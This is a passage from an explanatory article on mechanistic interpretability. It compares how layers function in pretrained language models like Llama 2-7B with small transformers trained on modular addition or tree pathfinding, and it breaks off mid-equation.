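# How layer roles differ between pretrained language models and small transformers trained on one task

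## Two kinds of transformer and what a layer does in them

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of identically designed layers to make a prediction. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers also train much smaller transformers on a single task, such as adding two numbers, because they have a realistic chance of understanding everything inside a small network. Much of the knowledge in mechanistic interpretability, the field that attempts this kind of understanding, comes from these small models. How much of it applies to language models depends partly on what the layers in each kind of transformer have to do.

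A task-dedicated model is a small transformer that learns one task, usually an algorithmic one, from scratch. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113 (100 and 50 make 37). The task has 12,769 possible questions and 113 possible answers. A pretrained language model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, across a broad range of writing. Llama 2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, is a pretrained language model with 32 layers. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, according to the copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The adding model's one layer can be used entirely for modular addition, while Llama's layers have to handle occasional arithmetic along with spelling,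 grammar, names, facts, code and everything else that people write down.

### From tokens to a prediction

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words often have their own token, while other words are split into fragments. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the example of "table", which can reach a model as one token or as the pair "ta" and "ble". Neither fragment means anything like a table, so when the word is split, the model has to put it together internally. The adding model doesn't have to assemble numbers this way, because every number from 0 to 112 is a single token. Each question consists of two numbers and an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the position of the equals sign.

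An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector, which has 128 numbers in the adding model and 4,096 in Llama 2-7B. The layers then process these vectors, each layer using an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer.

Attention moves information between token positions. The sublayer contains several heads that run in parallel, four in the adding model and 32 in every layer of Llama 2-7B. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. To compute its output at position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at every visible position j, which in a language model means i itself and everything before it. The softmax function turns these comparisons into positive weights A(i,j) that sum to 1. The output is then

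W_O · Σ_j A(i,j) v(j),

a weighted average of the values v(j), multiplied by one more learned matrix, W_O. The query and key matrices settle which positions a head draws on; the value and output matrices settle what it carries over from them. Because the weights always sum to 1, a head has no direct way of attending to nothing.

The MLP processes each position separately. In the basic design, one matrix maps the vector at a position to a larger set of hidden units, called neurons. A nonlinear function is applied to each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original width. The adding model has 512 neurons in total, while Llama 2-7B has 11,008 per layer, or about 350,000 across all its layers.

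Neither sublayer replaces the vector that it receives. Both add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The residual stream is the running vector h at one token position, and h(l) is its value on entry to layer l. The attention sublayer adds a(l) to it, and the MLP adds m(l). In most designs the input to the MLP already includes a(l). Layer numbers start at 0, so Llama 2-7B has layers 0 to 31, and layer 8 is at a relative depth of 8/32, or 0.25.

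When the equation is written out over all layers, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every sublayer's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) build their analysis on this sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a component in layer 20 can directly use the output of a component in layer 2. The sum also explains why a trained model still gives an answer when a layer is removed, since the next layer receives a vector of the right size that lacks only the removed layer's contribution. But the removal also alters the input to every later layer, so the final output reflects both the missing contribution and the changes in what later layers compute.

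After the last layer, the output matrix W_U turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The next-token distribution is softmax(W_U · LN(h(L))), where L is the number of layers and LN is a normalization that rescales the vector. The adding model omits the normalization.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a language model with no layers. Its embedding would go straight to the output matrix, so it could at best reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger model also contains this direct path. It doesn't help the adding model, which produces its answer at the equals sign, because that token is the same in every question. The answer therefore depends entirely on what the model's one layer brings in from the two numbers.

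### Ways of looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the residual stream at one layer to predict some property of the text, such as whether the current word is a verb. If the probe succeeds, a linear function can recover that property from the residual stream at that layer, but the model may not use it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeat a known warning that probes can rely on features that have nothing to do with the model's own performance.

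The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the blogger nostalgebraist, needs no training. It applies the final normalization and the output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there, and shows which tokens score highest. This amounts to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. Intermediate layers may hold information in directions that the output matrix does not pick up, so an unintelligible reading does not prove that the model has no prediction yet. Belrose and colleagues found the lens unreliable on several model families. Their tuned lens first applies a learned linear map and shift, separate for each layer and fitted to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. It is more reliable, but its readings also depend on this fitted component, which is not part of the model.

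Activation patching intervenes in the computation. The researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which deals with letter counting, pairs "The number of a's in apple is" with the same sentence about "ada". The researcher then copies one internal value, such as the attention output of layer 5 at the last position, from the "apple" run into the "ada" run and lets the second run finish. If the answer shifts from two towards one, the copied value made a difference to the count. The usual scale is

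restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a score for the right answer to the clean prompt, here "apple". A share of 0 means that the copy had no effect, and a share of 1 that it restored the clean behaviour in full.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the copy matters. Copying a value from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the clean value was necessary. If two heads each supply the same information, restoring either one repairs the corrupted run, but corrupting only one leaves the clean run unharmed because the other still supplies the information. A researcher who ran only the second test on each head would conclude that neither mattered. Zhang and Nanda (2023),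 in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting a prompt can also lead to different interpretations.

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. For a whole layer, this gives h(l+1) = h(l), which is equivalent to deleting the layer. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

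Zero is the simplest replacement value but an arbitrary one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. If a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text, training fits the later layers to that constant. Zero ablation removes the constant and disrupts those layers, even though the head carried no information about the text, while mean ablation preserves it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives much the same reason for considering zero ablation the more aggressive method. Mean ablation also has a drawback, since the mean of many outputs may be a vector that the component never produces. Resampling avoids this but brings in information from another text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions.

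Researchers use these interventions mainly to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a specified behaviour. Ideally, ablating everything outside the circuit preserves the behaviour, and ablating the circuit itself removes it. Induction heads are a well-known example. A head in one layer records, at each position, which token came just before. A head in a later layer uses these records to find what followed the current token on its last appearance, and raises the score of that token. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", for example, the later head raises the score of "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, because the later head needs the earlier head's output as its input.

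### The four-stage hypothesis

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in pretrained language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed dividing the layers into four stages according to what they do. Their description of the stages relies on two kinds of MLP neuron: prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a specific set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower them.

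| Stage | Rough place | Proposed job | Signs the authors look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into representations of whole words and names | Severe damage from deletion or swapping; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Early to middle layers | Build up features of the text from context | Probes improve, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
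| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn the features into plausible next tokens | Prediction neurons appear; MLPs gain weight relative to attention |
| Residual sharpening, later residual calibration | Last layers | Remove leftover features and settle the final distribution | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

"Ensembling" here means that many components push the scores in roughly the right direction, so losing any one of them changes the total only a little.

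The last row gives two names because the paper was revised. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, adds Lee as an author and calls the stage "residual calibration" in its abstract. The new term implies less, since a model can adjust a distribution without narrowing it. The revision also drops the word "universal", which the first abstract applied to the stages.

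Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that a single layer may take part in more than one stage. The stages describe averages over a large amount of text, and particular tokens may follow other paths, for example when the model recalls a fact. Lad and colleagues also do not isolate what causes the differences between models. These caveats make the hypothesis more believable but harder to test. A model whose averages show no such order could refute it, but a middle layer that assembles an unusual surname would not, nor would a fact that is recalled unusually early.

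Researchers disagree about the number of stages. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, track the directions in the residual stream that carry information about the next token, and find three phases. In their account, candidates for the next token are present from the first phase on, in a form that the logit lens misses. Lad and colleagues, who relied on the logit lens, place the turn towards prediction around the middle. The disagreement comes partly from the method of measurement, and may also come from what counts as a prediction, since a learned lens at an early layer could be recovering little more than the "Barack Obama" statistics of the direct path.

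### Gradual refinement or circuits

Single layers may not have distinct roles at all. On the iterative-refinement view, which Belrose and colleagues adopt, each layer makes an incremental update to a provisional prediction of the next token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a version called "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers favour tokens that are frequent in general and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. If the iterative-refinement view is right, neighbouring layers should be nearly interchangeable, no single layer should matter much, and a good lens should show the prediction steadily approaching the final output.

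In the circuit view, which starts from components such as induction heads, particular heads and neurons perform particular steps. Some steps need the results of others, so the order of the components that perform them matters. A layer may be indispensable for one behaviour and irrelevant to another, so its average importance over a large body of text is a poor guide to its importance for either.

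The two views are hard to tell apart. If deleting a layer does little harm, that fits refinement by many similar layers. It fits circuits equally well if few of the tested tokens depended on that layer, or if later components compensated for part of the damage, an effect known as self-repair. A well-documented circuit shows that some components have fixed roles in one behaviour, but not how the model handles the rest of its text. Both views may also be true, for different behaviours or at different depths. The four-stage hypothesis already combines them by giving regions of the stack distinct jobs, with considerable redundancy within a region.

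Researchers can't use a one-layer model to tell whether layers refine each other's output or form a circuit. The model has no second layer to refine the output of the first, so any structure they find in it will look like a circuit.

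## How a small transformer trained on one task uses its layers

Researchers have traced almost all of the computation inside a few small transformers trained on one task. The best known is a one-layer model that adds numbers. A six-layer model that finds paths through trees shows how layers build on each other's results, which a one-layer model can't show. Every layer in both models works on the task, though neither model needs all of its parts.

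### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. If each number is represented as an angle, adding numbers means adding angles, and the count restarts after a full turn. Nanda and colleagues found that the model trained on modular addition uses this method, representing the angles with sines and cosines.

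Its embedding matrix places every number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. Attention and the MLP combine the coordinates of a and b into the coordinates of their sum, following two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

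sin w(a+b) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The weights between the MLP's neurons and the logits then give each possible answer c the score

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos(wc) + sin w(a+b) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers. The weights can store them, so this last step is just a weighted sum.

Suppose the model added modulo 7 and the question were 5 + 4, so that the right answer is 2. On the circle with k = 1, the number 5 sits at about (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). Putting these into the identities gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is where the number 2 sits. The answers then get these scores:

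| Answer c | Circle k = 1 | Circle k = 2 | Circle k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A single circle gives the right answer the highest score, but some wrong answers score almost as high. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap, because only the right answer scores highest on all of them. With 113 numbers, the closest wrong answers score much nearer to the right one. On the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but on the circle with frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other training runs of the same design, which differed only in their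 random starting point, each produced a model that relies on three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

The hard part for a transformer is multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), since most of its operations are sums. An attention head can multiply because its weights depend on the input and so do the values that it averages. At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between a and b, with at most 0.4% on average going to the equals sign itself. The weight on a is close to

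0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

with constants α and β that differ from head to head, and b gets the rest. To see where the product comes from, leave out the sine terms and let the head carry over only the cosine of each number. Its output is then

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²,

and expanding the square produces the term −2α cos(wa) cos(wb).

Only two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two carry over nearly the same values as each other, but one attends to a as much as the other attends to b. Their outputs therefore add up to a plain sum of both numbers' values, which makes the embeddings larger without computing anything new. The MLP presumably computes the products at the remaining three frequencies. Consistent with this, 433 of its 512 neurons closely follow a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of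 a single frequency.

### How far the evidence goes

A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in the model's logits. To test whether this description might still miss something the model needs, Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, and the test loss rose by only 3%. When they kept only the neuron activity along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the loss fell by half. Removing those ten directions and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (about 4.73). The description leaves out 79 neurons that don't fit the formula well, but the model evidently doesn't need whatever else they do.

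Two heads only enlarge the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this makes up for the effect of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which keeps the embedding matrix small. They report no experiment testing this explanation.

One of their ablations shows how zero ablation can mislead. The residual stream at the equals sign starts from the same vector in every question, so the residual connection around attention carries no information about a or b. Setting that connection to zero still raised the loss to 19.1. Setting all four heads to zero, which removes all the model's information about the question, raised it to 24.3. Comparing these losses makes a constant look almost as important as the input.

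The circle also allows more than one way of adding. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained models to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights in some of them, so that attention could no longer multiply. Those models still learned circular embeddings, but used them differently. They take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the model only has to identify the line, and an MLP can do that with absolute values. The resulting score is

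|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

This is the earlier score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. In the modulo 7 example, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1, because 5 and 1 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. Real models also show this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles of the embedding, a model with fixed attention dropped to 91.4% accuracy, while one with ordinary attention stayed at 100%.

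They call the midpoint method the Pizza algorithm and the other one the Clock. They mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions and found that models switch from Pizza to Clock as the proportion of learned attention increases, and that wider models need a higher proportion to switch. So even a complete description of one trained model may not hold for another model trained on the same task with a different width or a slightly different attention mechanism.

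### Climbing a tree, one edge per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model with one attention head per layer to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal node. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes with at most two children each, and the goal is always a node without children. The prompt lists the tree's edges as pairs of tokens, followed by the goal and then the root. The model wrote out the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that it had not seen in training.

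Suppose the edges include 3→7, 3→9, 7→2 and 2→8, the root is 3 and the goal is 8. The right path is 3, 7, 2, 8. The first step is difficult because the model has to choose between 7 and 9, and neither node alone indicates which one leads to 8. Searching downwards from 3 would mean exploring both branches. The model instead searches upwards from 8, which is simpler because every node has only one parent.

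Layer 0 prepares the search. At the second token of each edge, its head copies in the first token, so the position of 8 in the edge 2→8 holds both numbers. At the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, the same head copies in the goal, 8. The head in layer 1 then finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies its starting node, 2, to the last position. Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 2 and copies 7. The last position then holds a chain from 8 up to 7, which is a child of the root, and the model can answer 7.

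Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do the climbing "deduction heads." They work like induction heads in reverse, copying what came before the earlier occurrence of a token instead of what came after it. Layer 0 joins tokens, which leaves five layers for climbing. In general, a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges this way.

Results from linear probes support the account of layer 0. A probe at the second token of an edge could hardly identify the edge before layer 0 (an F1 score of 0.11) but identified it perfectly afterwards. F1 combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. At the first token, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because that position can't attend to the token that follows it.

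The researchers tested the climbing with causal scrubbing, a form of resample ablation in which the replacement comes from an input that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. They hypothesised that the head in layer l delivers the node l edges above the goal. They replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that height. The rest of the tree could differ, so the replacement should have caused errors if the head carried anything else important. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

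This is relevant to the disagreement between gradual refinement and circuits. Five neighbouring layers can perform the same operation, as they might in gradual refinement, but their order matters because each climbing step starts from the node that the previous layer found. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained a linear map after each layer to read out the best prediction available there, much like the tuned lens, and drew the results on the tree to show the search advancing. A researcher who saw only such readings from an unfamiliar model could easily mistake the search for gradual refinement of a guess.

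The analysis covers only prompts that list the tree's edges from the bottom up, although the training prompts listed them in random order. Preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with small variations. The researchers verified how layers 0 and 1 work by examining the weights directly. This was impractical for later layers because the MLPs in between complicate the connections, so the evidence for those layers comes from interventions and probes.

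### Paths longer than the model is deep

A tree with 16 nodes can contain paths of more than five edges, and the model solves most of these as well, partly by searching from several nodes at once. It runs the extra searches at what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are positions in the prompt that hold nothing useful, such as a comma or a token whose content is already stored at another position. At each register token, the model climbs from some node in the tree, using the same heads at the same time. If the last position has climbed from G through C to B, and a register token holds a chain from B up to A, the last two layers can join the two chains at B.

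The registers in the edge list climb the tree without information about the goal, which comes later in the prompt, so much of their work must go unused. To test whether the model ever uses it, the researchers replaced the register positions' contents after the fourth layer with contents from another tree. This had no effect for paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it significantly harmed performance on longer paths.

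But register tokens explain only part of the performance on long paths. The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that raises the scores of the current node's children if they have children of their own. A childless node is the wrong choice unless it is the goal, because no path continues from it. The heads implement this rule by addition. Every edge that doesn't start at the current node lowers the score of the node where it ends and raises the score of the node where it starts. For most nodes elsewhere in the tree, the two effects roughly cancel, but a childless node's score is only lowered. The score of a current node's child isn't lowered, because the edge to it starts at the current node, and it rises if the child has children. When Brinkmann and colleagues included both the registers and this rule in their causal scrubbing, they recovered most of the model's performance on paths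 of all lengths.

The limit of L − 1 edges applies to climbing one edge at a time. A transformer can get further with the same number of layers by joining chains. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) studies this with a three-layer transformer that has to follow a chain of facts for a fixed number of steps. Climbing as in the tree model would take it two steps, but it learned to follow three with perfect accuracy. Its accuracy was 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, a transformer with L layers starts to depend on a favourable order of the facts at 2^(L−1) steps, and even with a favourable order it can follow at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps. Both formulas give four steps for three layers. For six layers, the first gives 32. If it carries over to trees, the five-edge limit comes from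 the algorithm found in training, and six layers could in principle do much better.

The limit also applies only to a single pass through the model. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out intermediate steps, since each written step becomes input for the next pass. The tree model has to write the path from the root down without writing intermediate steps first, so it must finish most of the search before it writes the first node.

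### What the training conditions leave out

In both models, each token is a complete symbol of the task. In the adding model, 57 is one token, and it has one position on each circle before the first layer runs. The tree model's vocabulary has 35 tokens, including separate tokens for a node at the start of an edge and the same node at the end of one, so no layer has to work out which end of the edge a node is on. Brinkmann and colleagues say they chose a symbolic task partly to avoid representations spread over several tokens.

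The outputs are just as restricted. The adding model chooses among 113 numbers, all about equally common, so it doesn't have to predict what kind of token comes next or account for some answers being more frequent. The tree model's answer is always a node.

The adding model's training loss counts only the prediction at the equals sign, so the positions of a and b only have to supply information to that last position. The tree model's register tokens are similarly free, at least in effect, to serve as scratch space for a prediction made elsewhere. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has to predict the next token at every position. Even widening the task slightly adds separate things to learn. When Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer model on ordinary five-digit addition, the loss fell in several distinct drops, which correspond to the six tokens of the answer.

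The training conditions are documented, and they very plausibly explain why the layers are free for the task, since a model that never sees words split into pieces does not need to learn to reassemble them. This explanation is still an inference. The direct test would be to change one condition at a time, for example by splitting the numbers into fragments, and check whether an early layer learns to recombine them.

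### Spare capacity

A small model trained on one task can still have spare capacity. In the adding model, two of the four heads do what a larger embedding matrix could do, and the embedding contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the model barely use. In the tree model, how much capacity goes unused depends on the question. When the root is only four edges above the goal, the head in layer 5 has no edges left to climb and stops acting as a deduction head. On short paths, the model also doesn't use the chains in the register tokens.

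The adding model can hold two solutions at once. During training it first memorises its examples, then suddenly starts to answer new questions correctly thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the model did without its five key frequencies and with those frequencies alone. They found that the circular algorithm grew steadily from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, while the memorised answers were still in place and accuracy on new questions remained poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, cites later work that explains the switch as a competition between the two solutions, which differ in how efficiently they use weights.

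Layer roles are less clear when a model has more layers than the task needs. Nanda and colleagues trained five two-layer models on the same addition task. All five learned a version of the circular algorithm, but training was less stable, and all ended with a higher test loss than the one-layer model. The researchers looked for the algorithm in the second layer's MLP and in the logits, so it is unclear what the first layer contributed. Zhong and colleagues found clean circles in the embeddings of about 34% of their one-layer models, but in only 10%, 12% and 6% of the models with two, three and four layers. Perhaps the first layer of a deeper model does part of what the embedding does in a one-layer model. That would reconcile the two findings, but it is a guess. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the models without clean circles to future work.

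*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of redundancy. Schiffman searches the residual stream for directions that vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output. He calls a set of these directions an algorithmic core if it is both sufficient (the model keeps its accuracy when only those directions remain) and necessary (accuracy falls to about chance when they are removed). In one-layer models that predict a simple random process with four states, the core took up only three of the 64 dimensions. Removing three random dimensions instead did not change accuracy.

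Schiffman then trained three two-layer models to add modulo 53. They grokked at around epoch 800, and the core that appeared then was compact, with about 15 of 128 dimensions. When training continued with weight decay until epoch 20,000, the core grew to about 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed over this period, but the number that had to be removed before the model failed increased. The models had spread the same computation over more circles, approaching all 26 frequencies that exist for addition modulo 53, although a single one can be enough. When he turned weight decay off after grokking, the core stayed compact.

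Weight decay can encourage duplicate circles because it penalises the squares of the weights, and a sum of squares is smaller when the same total is spread over more terms. If one circle provides the whole margin between right and wrong answers with a strength of 1, the penalty is 1² = 1. If four equally useful circles provide the same margin with a strength of ¼ each, the penalty is 4 × (¼)² = ¼. Schiffman expresses this as minimising the sum of the squared strengths α_k subject to Σ α_k ψ_k ≥ δ, where ψ_k is how much circle k contributes to the margin per unit of strength and δ is the margin required. The solution makes each α_k proportional to ψ_k, so every circle that contributes to the margin gets some strength. The argument assumes that different circles use nearly separate sets of weights. The more weights they share, the less spreading reduces the penalty.

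This argument should also apply to the models of Nanda and colleagues, but those models still used only a handful of frequencies after 40,000 epochs with weight decay. Neither the second layer nor the smaller modulus seems to explain the difference, because their two-layer models used three to five frequencies and their one-layer models for addition modulo 53 used three or four. A more likely explanation is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it can't rely on any single one. Schiffman used a dropout rate of 0.1, while Nanda and colleagues used none in their main experiments. When they replaced weight decay with dropout at a rate of 0.2, their models used eight or nine frequencies, and they suspected that dropout creates a need for redundancy. Schiffman's comparison shows that weight decay drives the growth in his models, but perhaps only in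 combination with dropout. The two papers also count frequencies differently, which could explain part of the difference.

His result shows redundancy within a representation. It doesn't show that either of the two layers could be removed, but it does make ablations in small models harder to interpret. Right after grokking, removing about 15 dimensions made the addition fail, but late in training the same models could lose that many and still have working copies of the computation in the remaining dimensions. Ablating the same dimensions would therefore make them look essential at first and dispensable later, even though the algorithm hadn't changed.

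## Early layers: assembling words from tokens

Llama 2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four. Detokenization, the first of the four proposed stages, combines such pieces into a representation of the word's meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that nobody could predict the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling", so the model must store the connection somewhere. It can usually recognize the word only at its last token, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

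Detokenization can fail. Busigin and Pinter artificially split the word "advanced" in two ways and gave each version to Llama 2-7B. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as after the intact word, such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

### Separating attention from the MLP

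Busigin and Pinter study words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, 8,933 of them for Llama 2-7B. They run the model once on the intact word and once on an artificial split. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual stream vectors at the last fragment and at the intact word, taken after layer 30, the second-to-last layer. The model's most likely next token was the same for the split and intact word in 78% of cases in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% of cases in the lowest fifth. Canonicity therefore tracks behaviour fairly well, although a model might also handle a split word correctly when its vector differs from the intact word's.

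To find out which components assemble the word, they built pairs of splits that share one token. One split in each pair has high canonicity and the other has low canonicity. They copied the output of a single component at the last fragment from the successful split into the failed one, then measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. In this table, the numbers in brackets are canonicity values:

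| What the pair shares | Successful split | Failed split | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by layer 1 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 53% | at most 28% |
| First token | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

When both words end in "or", the last position starts out identical in both runs, so any difference there must come from the first fragment through attention. Copying layer 1's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run makes the vector after layer 30 resemble the one for "poor". No other single component at any layer had as large an effect on these pairs. When both words start with "fo", attention brings almost the same information to the last position in both runs, so copying its output changes almost nothing. The MLP's output still differs because its input also includes the last fragment, "lder" or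 "od".

Attention at layer 1 reads the previous token in ordinary text too, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with pairs of complete words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. In pairs with a shared last token, copying also increased how often the failed split led to the right word's most likely continuation, from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases. The figure for successful splits is 60.4%, so copying one attention output recovers a large part of the effect but not all of it.

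Most of the attention effect comes from three of layer 1's 32 heads. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together close 7%, and all three together close 39%. Their value vectors at the first fragment account for nearly the whole effect, while copying their queries, keys or attention patterns makes little difference. The heads therefore attend to the same place in both runs but carry different content from it. That content is still far from the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, though this is above the typical magnitude of about 0.016 for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

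The MLP's role is less clear. When Busigin and Pinter set the layer 1 MLP's output at the last fragment to zero, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. This was the largest drop for any MLP, but removing the layer 0 MLP caused a comparable drop, and 0.78 is still well above the 0.65 average for the lowest fifth of splits. Zero ablation can also do damage by removing a constant, as in the adding model.

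The result for pairs with a shared first token has another possible explanation. The MLP output copied from "fo" and "lder" might mainly identify the last fragment as "lder", which later layers then combine with "fo". Copying the output from another word ending in "lder" would be a useful control. Busigin and Pinter copied it from unrelated words, which closed only 12% of the gap. This shows that the output has to fit the word, but not that the MLP has already combined both fragments.

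### When the whole word becomes readable

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied when the residual stream at a split word's last fragment starts to resemble the whole word. In one experiment with Llama 2-7B, they split single-token words at random and compared the vector at the last fragment with every token's input embedding. The intact word's embedding became the closest match from about layer 8 on, and at layer 15 this was true for more than 80% of words. When the words were split by spelling mistakes instead, this share peaked at about 40%.

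Kaplan and colleagues also tested words that the tokenizer always splits. Busigin and Pinter had to leave these words out because they have no intact version for comparison. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector from the last fragment into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. Given vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the complete word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to reproduce the word. The model may never assemble these words at a single position, or it may represent them in a form that this prompt can't reveal.

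Layer 1 can do most of the assembly even if a whole-word vector appears only in layers 5 to 15, because the experiments behind these results measure different things. Copying an activation at layer 1 tests whether it contains what later layers need to finish the word. Kaplan and colleagues looked for a vector that already resembles an input embedding or can replace one. The word's last token can hold the needed information several layers before its vector meets either condition.

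Feucht and colleagues found a different sign of word assembly by training linear probes on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream at one position. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes became much worse in early layers at identifying that token and the ones before it. This didn't happen at other tokens, so the models seem to replace information about individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

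Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure", which may be too strong a word. In the repetition experiment, the model could still write out all the fragments of a word from a vector at layers 5 to 7, after the decline had begun. Either the model can produce the spelling of a word it has recognised, or information about the fragments survives in a form that the probes don't detect. The decline is also a poor way to detect individual words. Feucht and colleagues turned it into a score that rises when tokens inside a sequence become harder for the probes to identify, and falls when tokens outside it do. On 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences selected by the score for Llama 2-7B were multi-token words or names, but it missed about 98% of the multi-token words in the text.

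### Does the MLP look words up?

Kaplan and colleagues think that the model retrieves whole words from an internal lexicon in its MLPs. In the basic design, an MLP's output can be written as

m(x) = Σ_n f(k_n · x) v_n,

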